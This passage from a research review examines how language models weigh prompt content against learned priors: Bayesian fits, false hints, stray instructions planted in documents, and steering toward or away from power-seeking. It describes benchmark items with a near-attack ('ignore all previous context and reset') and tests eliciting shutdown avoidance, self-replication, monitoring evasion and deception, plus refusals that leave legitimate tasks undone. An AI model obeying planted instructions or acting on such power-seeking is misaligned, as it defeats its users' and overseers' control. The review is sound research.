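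Because the main fits used models of 7B to 9B from three different families, they don't show how b, γ and α change with scale. Bigelow and colleagues also fit one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, equally well. It adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The central hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the 70B model could have switched sooner either because its prior was weaker or because it drew stronger evidence from the examples. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because developers could strengthen a weak prior with more post-training, but they can't easily reduce the evidence a model draws from examples without also making it worse at learning from the examples its users provide.

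### What post-training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used a related formula to ask whether post-training changes a model's prior or its knowledge of a task. For two competing tasks, it implies

log posterior odds = log(ρ₁ ÷ ρ₂) + K × N × log(P₁ ÷ P₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the tasks, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each task gives to an example in the prompt. K is the efficiency with which the model uses the examples. Unlike in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, every example adds the same amount.

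One study trained small networks on synthetic text from five sources, each with its own statistical pattern, and then fine-tuned them on one of the sources. Examples in the prompt could bring back the patterns that fine-tuning had suppressed. A modest amount of fine-tuning changed the networks' priors a lot but their knowledge of each source much less. The priors shifted more slowly in larger networks, so suppressing a pattern took more fine-tuning. This hints that larger models need more post-training, but the largest network had only 114 million parameters.

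Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, did more than change the prior. The networks became worse at modelling even the preferred source, and all the formulas fitted worse as this training went on.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three of the same personas. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of the unwanted behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior probability still approached its maximum. In both formulas, evidence keeps growing with the number of examples, so a stronger prior delays the shift to the unwanted behaviour but doesn't prevent it, unless the prompt reaches its maximum length first.

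They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior, but their fitted values make that hard to be sure of. On the three persona tests, K was 58% to 76% lower in the tuned model than in the base model. A lower K would mean that each example counts for less, which is more than a change of prior. On the harmful requests, however, K was more than twice as high in the tuned model. The fitted values of P changed too, and different combinations of K and P can produce nearly the same curve, so K alone can't show whether tuning changes only the prior.

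### What researchers have found inside the network

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for where in a model it is determined whether the answer comes from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and told it either to ignore the statement or to rely on it when answering a question. They counted the model as correct only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning on this task, it did so 95% of the time.

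The researchers then used activation patching between runs with the two instructions. Copying the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 of 32 was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the prompt became likely only after layer 24, which suggests the middle layers record which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

Minder and colleagues found a single direction in layer 16 that controls whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. A direction is a fixed way of combining a layer's activations into one number. When they removed the written instruction and set that number to 6, the model tended to answer from the prompt, and at −6 it tended to answer from memory. It answered correctly in both settings 83% of the time. The same direction worked in the ordinary instruct model, which scored 73%, significantly better than it did with written instructions. In the base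 model, the direction failed completely when the prompt had no examples but worked well when it had ten examples. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions of their own.

This direction favours a source of answers, whatever the answer is, whereas the steering vectors of Bigelow and colleagues favour one persona's answers. In the formula, it is closer to changing how much the prompt counts than to changing the prior on a particular hypothesis. It was less effective when the model had to use the false statement in a calculation than when it could copy the answer. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction affects instruction-following in general. It wouldn't determine which of two instructions in the same prompt the model follows, such as a developer's or a user's.

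According to the account of children's self-control, older children hold a goal more firmly in ongoing brain activity. If scale had a similar effect, larger models might be better at controlling their own activations on request. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, measured this in 25 open models of 4B to 744B parameters. They asked each model to copy a sentence exactly while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as bread. They measured how strongly the model's activations represented that topic and combined six measures, including control over intensity and timing, into a score from 0 to 1.

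Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and didn't track model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, while the 744B model scored 0.271. In most families, newer models tended to score lower. In the Gemma family, for example, scores fell from 0.389 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.351 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.249 for Gemma 4 31B. But two Olmo models' scores rose during training, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 after post-training. Training therefore seems to improve this ability, but larger or newer models aren't necessarily better at it.

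Low scores don't show that newer models are worse at following instructions. Thinking about bread doesn't change the sentence the model has to copy, so a model could score poorly here and still reverse every sentiment label on request. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may have reduced this kind of control, or that the control may have moved into forms their measures miss. The results do raise a concern about the other experiments in this section, because Llama 3.1 8B, which Bigelow, Arora, Minder and their colleagues all used, may have activations that respond to instructions unusually clearly. If so, findings about its internal workings may not carry over well to newer models.

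### Is the Bayesian description more than a good fit?

Many formulas produce similar S-shaped curves, so a close fit to a Bayesian formula is weak evidence that a model does anything like Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to results from seven instruction-tuned models with 1B to 405B parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation, and 0.168 for a power law of the kind used to describe many-shot jailbreaking. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On the synthetic text, the Bayesian formula best predicted a whole curve from its first 5%. Given the first 10%, the power law did better on the three largest networks.

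There are theoretical reasons to expect roughly Bayesian behaviour. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into two parts: the gap between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. How small the gap is in real models has to be measured empirically, with tests that a non-Bayesian learner could fail.

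Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed one such test. Suppose a model sees 50 coin tosses and then makes up more. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data doesn't matter. Most models passed when they invented 25 tosses, although GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more frequent with 100 invented tosses. Most models also failed a version of the test that used numbers drawn from a bell curve.

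Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results are convincing evidence against exact Bayesian inference in the models they tested, which also included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The results are weaker evidence against the claim that a Bayesian formula approximates the models' behaviour because, as the researchers acknowledge, a small chance of error at each step can build up over a long sequence generated by the model.

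Another test checks whether a model keeps track of how much evidence it has. After one head in two tosses, or 20 heads in 40, a Bayesian observer with no initial preference gives heads a probability of 0.5. One more head raises this to 0.6 in the first case but only 0.51 in the second. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this principle to test nine open models with 8B to 397B parameters. Some prompts listed 64 tosses one by one, and others gave only the total numbers of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted for. For an ideal observer, the answer is 64 in both formats.

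The models' answers ranged from 20 to 53 for the lists and from 9 to 151 for the summaries, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a list and a summary led to the same initial estimate, the new tosses usually moved one estimate much further than the other. Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time instead of carrying forward a count. If this is right, the same evidence can count for more or less depending on how the prompt presents it, so γ isn't a fixed property of a model.

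Reasoning in writing largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were listed or summarized. Among recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms close to the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

Li and colleagues also qualify the idea that steering changes the prior. They confirm that steering acts as a constant shift if it stays on throughout. But when they applied it only once, to the activations at the end of a list of tosses, two 8B models lost most of the effect after 16 new tosses. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of it, compared with 42% of the effect of real tosses. A 27B model with a different architecture kept the effect of steering about as well as that of real tosses.

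Another possibility is that models mostly copy patterns from the prompt without inferring a rule. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by wandering between neighbouring words on either a grid or a ring. They fitted a version of the log-odds formula and found a lower prior for the grid, which takes more information to describe. Simple copying shouldn't depend on the complexity of the whole structure. But complexity may not have caused the difference, since the grid and the ring also differ in how many neighbours each word has. The researchers then mixed the two kinds of sequence and found that the model's activations represented both structures separately. They conclude that copying and inference probably work side by side.

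A stricter test of the effect of scale would use several sizes of model from one family. Researchers could measure each model's prior from its answers with no examples, estimate γ and α from short prompts, and then predict where the model will flip on longer ones, including prompts that present the same evidence in a different form. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence that the formula does more than fit a curve to existing data. Its parameters would then show whether larger models flip after fewer examples because their priors are weaker or because each example influences them more.

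## Do larger models get better at choosing which text to follow?

The formulas in the previous section treat everything in a prompt as evidence for one answer or another. But a real prompt may combine a user's request with a forwarded email, a web page and someone's mistaken belief, and only some of that text should affect the answer. A model that followed all of it would override its prior easily but still be suggestible. Overriding the prior amounts to control only if the model also works out which text to follow.

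Whether larger models get better at choosing which text to follow seems to depend on what they have to reject. They tend to be better at rejecting a bare false statement about something they know. But they are often no better at ignoring stray instructions in a document, and in one model family the larger models are much worse.

### The pull of a word in the prompt

Language models tend to favour words merely because they appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment and found it in every model it tested, regardless of size, family or post-training. It isn't always harmful. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about the main language of Russia came first.

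Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with size. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111M to 13B parameters, and repeated the experiment on six Pythia models, from 410M to 12B. Each model had to complete a factual sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", after a short text that contained a competing word. The researchers looked at that word's logit, the raw score that a model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities:

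pull = the word's logit with the text − its logit without the text

The table shows the average pull in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, with an example of each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Example | Competing word | 111M | 13B | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| Related statement | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
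| Irrelevant statement | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random word | Telescope. | Telescope | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

The exponent b comes from fitting pull = a × N^b, where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the pull of a false statement by 10^(−0.33), or about 0.47, and the pull of a random word by 10^0.217, or about 1.65. In the Pythia models, the pull of false statements also fell with size (b = −0.26), and the pull of random words also rose (b = +0.16).

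We can treat the averages as if they were the scores for Berlin and Munich to see how this affects an answer. With no text in front of the question, the 111M model gives Berlin 4.62 and Munich 3.65, so Berlin leads by 0.97. The false statement raises Berlin to 7.82 and Munich to 13.35, so Munich leads by 5.53 and is about 250 times as likely as Berlin. In the 13B model, Berlin leads by 2.10 without the statement and by 1.03 with it, so even with the false statement Berlin is almost three times as likely as Munich.

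The habit's lead, h, grew from 0.97 to 2.10, while g, the amount by which the statement shifted the balance, fell from 6.50 to 1.07. The larger model therefore knew the capital better, and the same false statement moved it much less. None of the smaller Cerebras-GPT models kept the right answer ahead on average, but every Pythia model did, including the 410M one, so training matters as well as size.

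A random word reduces the right answer's lead more in the larger model, but the larger model still finishes with a bigger lead. The lead falls from 6.27 to 5.54 in the 111M model and from 10.42 to 8.24 in the 13B model. The larger model is therefore no closer to giving a random word such as "Telescope" as the capital of Germany.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger tendency both to copy words from the prompt and to filter out content that conflicts with their stored knowledge. Filtering would outweigh copying on false and related statements, while the other texts would trigger only copying. They didn't look inside the models for either process. They also describe the split as one between text with meaning and text without it, which can't be quite right, because "Dolphins are mammals" is meaningful and its influence grew with size too. The split may instead depend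 on whether the text is relevant to the question.

These are base models with at most 13B parameters, and the texts are statements rather than instructions. The experiment therefore shows which words influence a model, but it is only weak evidence of whose wishes the model would follow.

### False hints and legitimate instructions

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, came closer to testing a choice between sources. They took a smaller and a larger post-trained model from each of four families and gave them multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" when the answer was B. In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on average.

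One possible explanation is that larger models give less weight to anything besides the question. Samsami and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt in other ways. The table shows the percentage of questions that two Llama 3.1 models answered correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question.

| Prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 68 | 82 |
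| False hint | 14 | 58 |
| True hint | 100 | 99 |
| Instruction to give a wrong answer | 43 | 18 |
| Options without the question | 39 | 45 |

True hints raised the 70B model's score to 99%, so it did use hints when it didn't know the answer. It also followed the instruction to answer wrongly better than the 8B model did. A stronger prior alone would have made it resist both that instruction and the false hint. It resisted only the false hint, which is decent evidence that it treated the two as different kinds of text.

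The models' written answers show the difference. One question asked for the value of 1 << 3 in Python, and the hint pointed to 3. The 8B model explained the operator and arrived at 4, but still chose 3. The 70B model began by correcting the hint and chose 8, the right answer.

The control for obedience gave less clear results in some cases. On ARC's science questions, the 70B Llama model still answered correctly 66% of the time when instructed to answer wrongly, compared with 44% for the 8B model. The Gemma 2 models mostly ignored the instruction. The 9B version's accuracy on ARC rose from 58% to 69%, even though it had resisted false hints better than the 2B version.

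Samsami and colleagues also asked whether the larger models had memorised the test. They trained the 8B Llama model on the MMLU questions and compared it with one that hadn't been trained on them. As more of each question was deleted, both models lost accuracy similarly, and both stayed above chance even with the whole question removed. The researchers take this as evidence that models infer a lot from the answer options, though they don't rule out that memorisation helped somewhat.

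Resistance to false hints largely disappeared where the models had low accuracy to begin with. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a false hint cut the 8B model's accuracy from 36% to 0% and the 70B model's from 42% to 3%. Guessing gives 25%, so many of their right answers were probably lucky, and following a hint is reasonable when the alternative is a guess. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the results on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, because both models got more than 60% right without a hint. With a false hint, they got no more than 3% right.

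### How the claim reaches the model

The hints were bare assertions, and newer studies that put more pressure on models don't find that larger models reliably do better. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave models well-constructed false evidence and measured how strongly they believed the claims it supported. Belief scores were an average of 4.8% higher for a 72B open model than for a 32B version, so the larger model was slightly more misled.

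The gap was larger in conversation. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models kept their answers under persuasion. The 7B Qwen 2.5 model averaged 49.3% on robustness, and the 72B version averaged 32.5%. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found a less regular pattern, in which some mid-sized models gave in sharply when a user claimed authority and some larger ones resisted somewhat better.

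A plausible reason for the difference is that a longer argument contains reasoning to follow, while a bare hint does not. Larger models may accept a bad argument because they can follow its reasoning. The false scientific theories described earlier, which included worked examples, fit this explanation. However, the studies also differ in their models, questions and scoring, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of argument.

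Wording matters even for a single sentence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each and found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models deferred less to false beliefs. The researchers kept only facts that a model got right without the false statement. After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", they asked separately whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They counted the model as accepting the belief only if it said yes to London and no to Paris.

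Averaged over the models, the more persuasive wordings included formal language, appeals to authority, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", and phrasing suited to a small child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." Wordings were less persuasive when they expressed the belief tentatively or attributed it to someone else, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London."

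Some of these differences are sensible. A brother's opinion is weaker evidence than an encyclopedia, and a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" presumably wants the model to go along with it. But calling the model "sweetie" isn't evidence for a claim. Differences between broad types of wording tended to grow with model size in Gemma 3 and in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which suggests that larger models are more selective about what they accept. However, the ranking of individual wordings combines models of all sizes, so it doesn't show whether larger models have better reasons for what they accept.

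Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models are a major exception to the overall trend. They deferred to false beliefs at a high rate at every size, and the tuned 8B version did so 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version. Much of the strongest evidence that larger models get worse at choosing which text to follow comes from the same model family.

### Stray instructions in a document

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models can process a document without obeying instructions left inside it. In one item, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in a pasted incident report. Notes from colleagues follow the report. One colleague wants lines of at most 15 characters, another wants any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants a numbered list for a slide. The model should extract the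 information and ignore all three notes.

Every item contains three such distractions, drawn from a pool of more than 40. The main tasks include translating, editing, extracting information and continuing a story. Some prompts put the task and the document in one message, some supply the document first and the task later, and others put the task in the system prompt. GPT-4o judged each answer on five criteria: doing the task, ignoring each of the three distractions, and keeping the right format. An answer passed only if it met all five.

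With step-by-step thinking switched off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97% for the 0.6B model to 37.6% for the 235B model. The strict scoring magnifies the difference. If distractions were the only cause of failure and models responded to each one independently, these pass rates would mean that the smallest model ignored each of the three distractions about 87% of the time (0.87³ ≈ 0.66) and the largest about 72% of the time (0.72³ ≈ 0.37). That is still a substantial decline, but by this estimate the largest model ignored most distractions.

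As on Memo Trap, small models are a poor baseline. A small model may ignore a note about slides because it doesn't recognise the note as a request or can't combine it with the main task, rather than because of where the note came from.

It also isn't always obvious that the larger model is wrong. A user who pastes in a manager's request for a numbered list might be pleased to get one. Although the benchmark focuses on harmless leftover text, some distractions are close to attacks. A story about a lighthouse contains a fake system message that tells the reader to "ignore all previous context and reset", and some items falsely claim the highest priority. A single pass rate doesn't separate excessive helpfulness from a failure to resist these near-attacks.

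Thinking before answering lowered scores in the ordinary Qwen3 models of up to about 32B parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. It raised scores in the three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30B, 80B and 235B parameters in total but use only some of them for each token. The 30B mixture-of-experts model benefited despite being slightly smaller than the 32B ordinary one, so total size alone can't explain when thinking helps. Models from other families, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than Qwen3, but none ignored the distractions reliably.

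Su and colleagues also measured the perplexity of 131 of the 235B model's worst answers. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For the 0.6B model, the average perplexity of these bad answers was 2.24 times that of correct ones, compared with 1.30 times for the 32B model. The researchers conclude that larger models distinguish less between doing the task and following a distraction.

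That may be true, but the 235B Qwen3 model wrote the bad answers, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like the 235B model than the 0.6B model does, and this alone could lead them to assign the bad answers a higher probability. A fairer comparison would use correct and bad answers from the same model.

### Knowing what is true and knowing who is speaking

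A model needs different kinds of judgment to reject false statements and to ignore stray instructions. "The capital of Germany is Munich" conflicts with something the model learned in training, so better knowledge gives it more reason to reject the sentence. A request for lines of 15 characters isn't a claim, so the model can't reject it as false. The reason to ignore it is that a colleague wrote it to somebody else, and general knowledge won't help the model recognize this unless it keeps track of who is speaking to whom.

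Scale may even make the second problem harder. A larger model is better at recognising a request in a messy document and carrying it out, so g rises, and there is little prior to counteract it. The user's instruction partly counteracts it, but many distractions are compatible with that instruction. For example, a model can extract the names from an incident report as the user asked and also follow a distracting request to put them in a numbered list.

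*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests whether models can tell a user's own words from pasted text when the two hardly conflict in facts or instructions. The prompts ask a model to edit a pasted text, and the line after the text is a casual remark from the user, such as "I barely slept last night." The remark asks for nothing and shouldn't appear in the edited text. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro added it to a technical question, so the edited version began with the writer's "sleepless night".

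All 20 models made this mistake, on between 7.7% and 66.7% of the 300 texts. Size had no consistent effect. The rate fell from 52.0% in the 4B Gemma 3 model to 27.7% in the 27B one, but it rose from 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 19.0% in Llama-3.3-70B. Among the frontier models, the rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Marking the start and end of the pasted text reduced errors much more reliably than increasing model size did. It significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models, to 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a blank line before the remark didn't significantly reduce it in any of them. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to infer where the pasted text starts and ends, which the user knows but the prompt doesn't show. Also telling the models to leave out everything beyond the markers cut the error further, but 16 of Opus 4.8's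 outputs on 50 Python editing tasks were then no longer valid code, half of them because the model had copied the markers into the program.

Models also seem to use style to judge where text came from. When editing code, Opus 4.8 never included casual remarks, but it included 81% of remarks that looked like code comments. The two kinds of remark also differed in meaning, so style may not explain the gap. If it does, it is a weak safeguard, because anyone who writes text for a model to read can imitate the surrounding style. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested instructions planted as deliberate attacks and found that their success rate neither rose nor fell steadily with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family.

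### Training models to choose

A model can get better at choosing which text to follow without getting larger. Li and colleagues, whose test uses false scientific rules, trained models on pairs of prompts that share a question and a correct answer. In one prompt of each pair, the rule shown by the examples applies. In the other, the examples follow somebody's private theory or a rule that nobody has adopted, and the model has to ignore it. The training rewards only the final answer, so the model has to learn from the surrounding text when a rule applies.

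In Qwen3-14B, this training raised the share of realistic answers by 12.75 percentage points, to 36.87%. Accuracy on the general test of in-context learning also rose, by 6.13 points, so the model hadn't just become reluctant to learn from examples. The gain in realistic answers was smaller in the 8B model and absent in the 4B one. Perhaps larger models have more of the necessary ability but ordinary training doesn't bring it out, though three sizes from one family are too few to establish that. Even after the training, the 14B model chose the false rule more often than the true one.

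Li and colleagues also checked whether the training had taught an 8B model to reject any rule with a label like "private". They described the same rule as private in one prompt and official in another, and stated in both that it applied to the question. The model gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time.

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new prompts with stray instructions, rewarding each answer by how many of the five criteria it met. All the training prompts put the task and document in a single message, but the model also improved on the other formats.

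| Where the task appeared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the document | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| A later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The largest gain was 15.5 percentage points, and scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly. The trained 8B model averaged about 69% over the three formats, a little above the untrained 0.6B model, so performance doesn't have to decline with scale. However, the same procedure generated both the training prompts and the benchmark, with the same kinds of distractions, so the improvement might not extend to an unfamiliar kind of stray instruction, or to one from an attacker who has studied the defence. Developers can also train a model to rank the sources of its instructions, which deals more directly with where an instruction comes from.

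## Does stronger override make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour?

In the reversal experiments, the largest Qwen3.5 model nearly always gave a wrong answer when told to. That doesn't make it safer, and developers need to know whether they can use the same ability to stop dangerous behaviour and whether other people can use it to trigger such behaviour.

### Two suffixes about power-seeking

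Steerability is how much a given intervention changes a model's behaviour. A model may respond strongly to one kind of intervention, such as further training, an instruction in the prompt or an attack, and hardly at all to another. Hoscilowicz therefore treats steerability as a measurement tied to a particular test and scoring method, whether the steering is authorised (by developers and users) or unauthorised (by attackers).

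Hoscilowicz used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication, evading monitoring, hacking and deception. Some theorists expect capable AI systems to behave in these ways because doing so helps achieve almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

Each prompt ended with one of two short suffixes. One encouraged the model to put finishing its task first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required transparency and compliance with human overrides, and ruled out deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed power-seeking behaviour. The steerability gap is

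gap = power-seeking rate with the encouraging suffix − rate with the discouraging suffix

The experiment covered two sizes of Qwen3 model, each in base, instruction-tuned and "Thinking" variants, the last optimised for longer reasoning. The table shows the rates as percentages and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Encouraging suffix | Discouraging suffix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
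| 4B instruction-tuned | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 30B instruction-tuned | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

Post-training changed the gap much more than size did. The gap was 25 to 29 points wider in the post-trained models than in the base model at 4B, and 34 to 44 points wider at 30B. Going from 4B to 30B widened it by 11 points in the instruction-tuned variant, but narrowed it by 8 points in the base variant and 3 in the Thinking variant. Size alone therefore didn't consistently make these models easier to steer.

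A wide gap combines a shift a developer would want with one an attacker would want, so it isn't simply good news. In the instruction-tuned variant, about 10 of the 11 extra points came from the larger model responding more to the encouraging suffix. The Thinking variant had a narrower gap at 30B, but the larger model sought power less often under both suffixes, which is arguably the better result for safety.

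Instruction tuning also made the 30B model easier to steer in both directions, by about the same amount. It lowered the power-seeking rate under the discouraging suffix from 25.35% to 2.82%, and raised the rate under the encouraging suffix from 60.00% to 81.69%.

Small differences in the table mean little. The rates for the post-trained models all match whole numbers out of 71, so 2.82% is probably two responses and 4.23% three. With samples this small, even a ten-point difference could easily arise by chance. The rates also depend on the automatic judge that scored the responses, and they might change if the suffixes were worded differently. Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points and relies only on the large ones.

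The discouraging suffix may also work partly by making models refuse. The 30B instruction-tuned model refused 19.72% of the time under that suffix and 12.68% under the encouraging one. A refusal prevents the dangerous behaviour, but it may also leave a legitimate task undone. Every prompt had one suffix or the other, so the results don't show how the models behave by default or how far each suffix moved them from it.

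More importantly, the two suffixes were never tested against each other. Either one could have come from a developer, a user or an attacker, and the model had no reason to distrust it. The experiment shows that a short text can greatly shift behaviour in either direction. To test authorised control, an experimenter would put the prohibition in the developer's system prompt and the encouragement in a user's message, then check which one the model followed.

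The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Besides prompting such a model, an attacker can fine-tune it to remove its refusals altogether. Hoscilowicz argues that the only widely used way for developers to keep control while limiting attackers is to withhold the weights and offer access through an online service. This still leaves the model open to attacks through the prompt.

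### Early signs in InstructGPT and GPT-4

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had already reported this problem. It compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the models OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for safe and respectful text, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

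The researchers found the same when they asked models of equal size for maximally biased text, so the difference came from post-training. They wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they tend to follow even harmful instructions. This was partly the researchers' own choice, since in this work they allowed the models to produce harmful text if a user asked for it. They also found that training on human feedback made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. This fits Hoscilowicz's experiment, where post-training also had the larger effect.

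A year later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*. They gave both models 1,200 text openings likely to lead to toxic continuations, generated 25 continuations of each and recorded the toxicity score of the worst one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary system prompt, these scores averaged 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and 0.38 for GPT-4. With an adversarial system prompt, they averaged 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.94 for GPT-4.

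They found a larger difference when they asked the models to agree or disagree with stereotypes. One system prompt permitted offensive statements, and another encouraged bias against the particular group in the question. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised the agreement rate by 0.346 in GPT-3.5 and 0.535 in GPT-4. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, so its good default behaviour didn't predict its behaviour under hostile instructions.

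Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse because it followed instructions more precisely. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the two models differ in more than size.

### How newer models respond

Newer models remain easy to steer in what they say about values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max scenarios in which values conflict, and added an instruction to favour one of ten values. The chosen value rose to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, even when it was power or hedonism, which the models had ranked low without the instruction.

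They also gave ten models prompts that argued for one side of a conflict from a stakeholder's point of view. This redirected the values the models expressed in 93 of 100 combinations. A developer could use either method to make a model put more weight on caution, but an attacker could use it to do the opposite. The models were only writing about hypothetical decisions, and they might be harder to steer when they have tools and can act.

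Models from different developers vary a lot in how far their expressed values shift on request. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked models to express values at four intensities, from strong rejection to strong support. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted furthest in both directions, and could be steered substantially away from benevolence and concern for others. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral-3.1 shifted less, especially when asked to reject a value.

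Resistance can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), researchers framed prompts to favour either government power or individual rights, and measured how far models endorsed actions that limit rights. Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in English, Romanian and Chinese, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages but not others. Models of different sizes within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families generally showed similar patterns, so a model's family seems to matter more than its size on this topic.

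### Political personas and model size

Political opinions show a clearer effect of size. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. They varied the language, wording and answer format across 300 configurations, so the results don't depend on a single prompt.

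Larger models followed political personas more clearly. Without a persona, Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73, slightly to the left. It scored +6.94 when asked to play a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 when asked to play a Marxist. The smallest Gemma model stayed near zero whatever its persona, which reflected answers with no consistent political direction rather than committed centrism.

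The table shows the percentage of Gemma 3's answers that pointed in a given direction. If the answers didn't depend on the statement, the percentage would be 50%.

| Persona | Direction measured | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Economic left | 50 | 56 | 61 | 71 |
| Libertarian right | Economic right | 50 | 53 | 81 | 85 |
| Authoritarian left | Economic left | 50 | 58 | 84 | 89 |
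| Authoritarian left | Socially authoritarian | 50 | 48 | 47 | 53 |
| Authoritarian right | Socially authoritarian | 50 | 53 | 76 | 81 |

The 27B model leaned left most consistently by default, but it also gave right-wing economic answers most consistently when a persona called for them. Both h and g grew with size, and g grew enough to outweigh h. The Qwen 3 models showed a similar but weaker trend. A model with a firmer default therefore isn't necessarily harder to steer. Debevc and colleagues caution that four sizes in each of two families don't establish a general scaling law.

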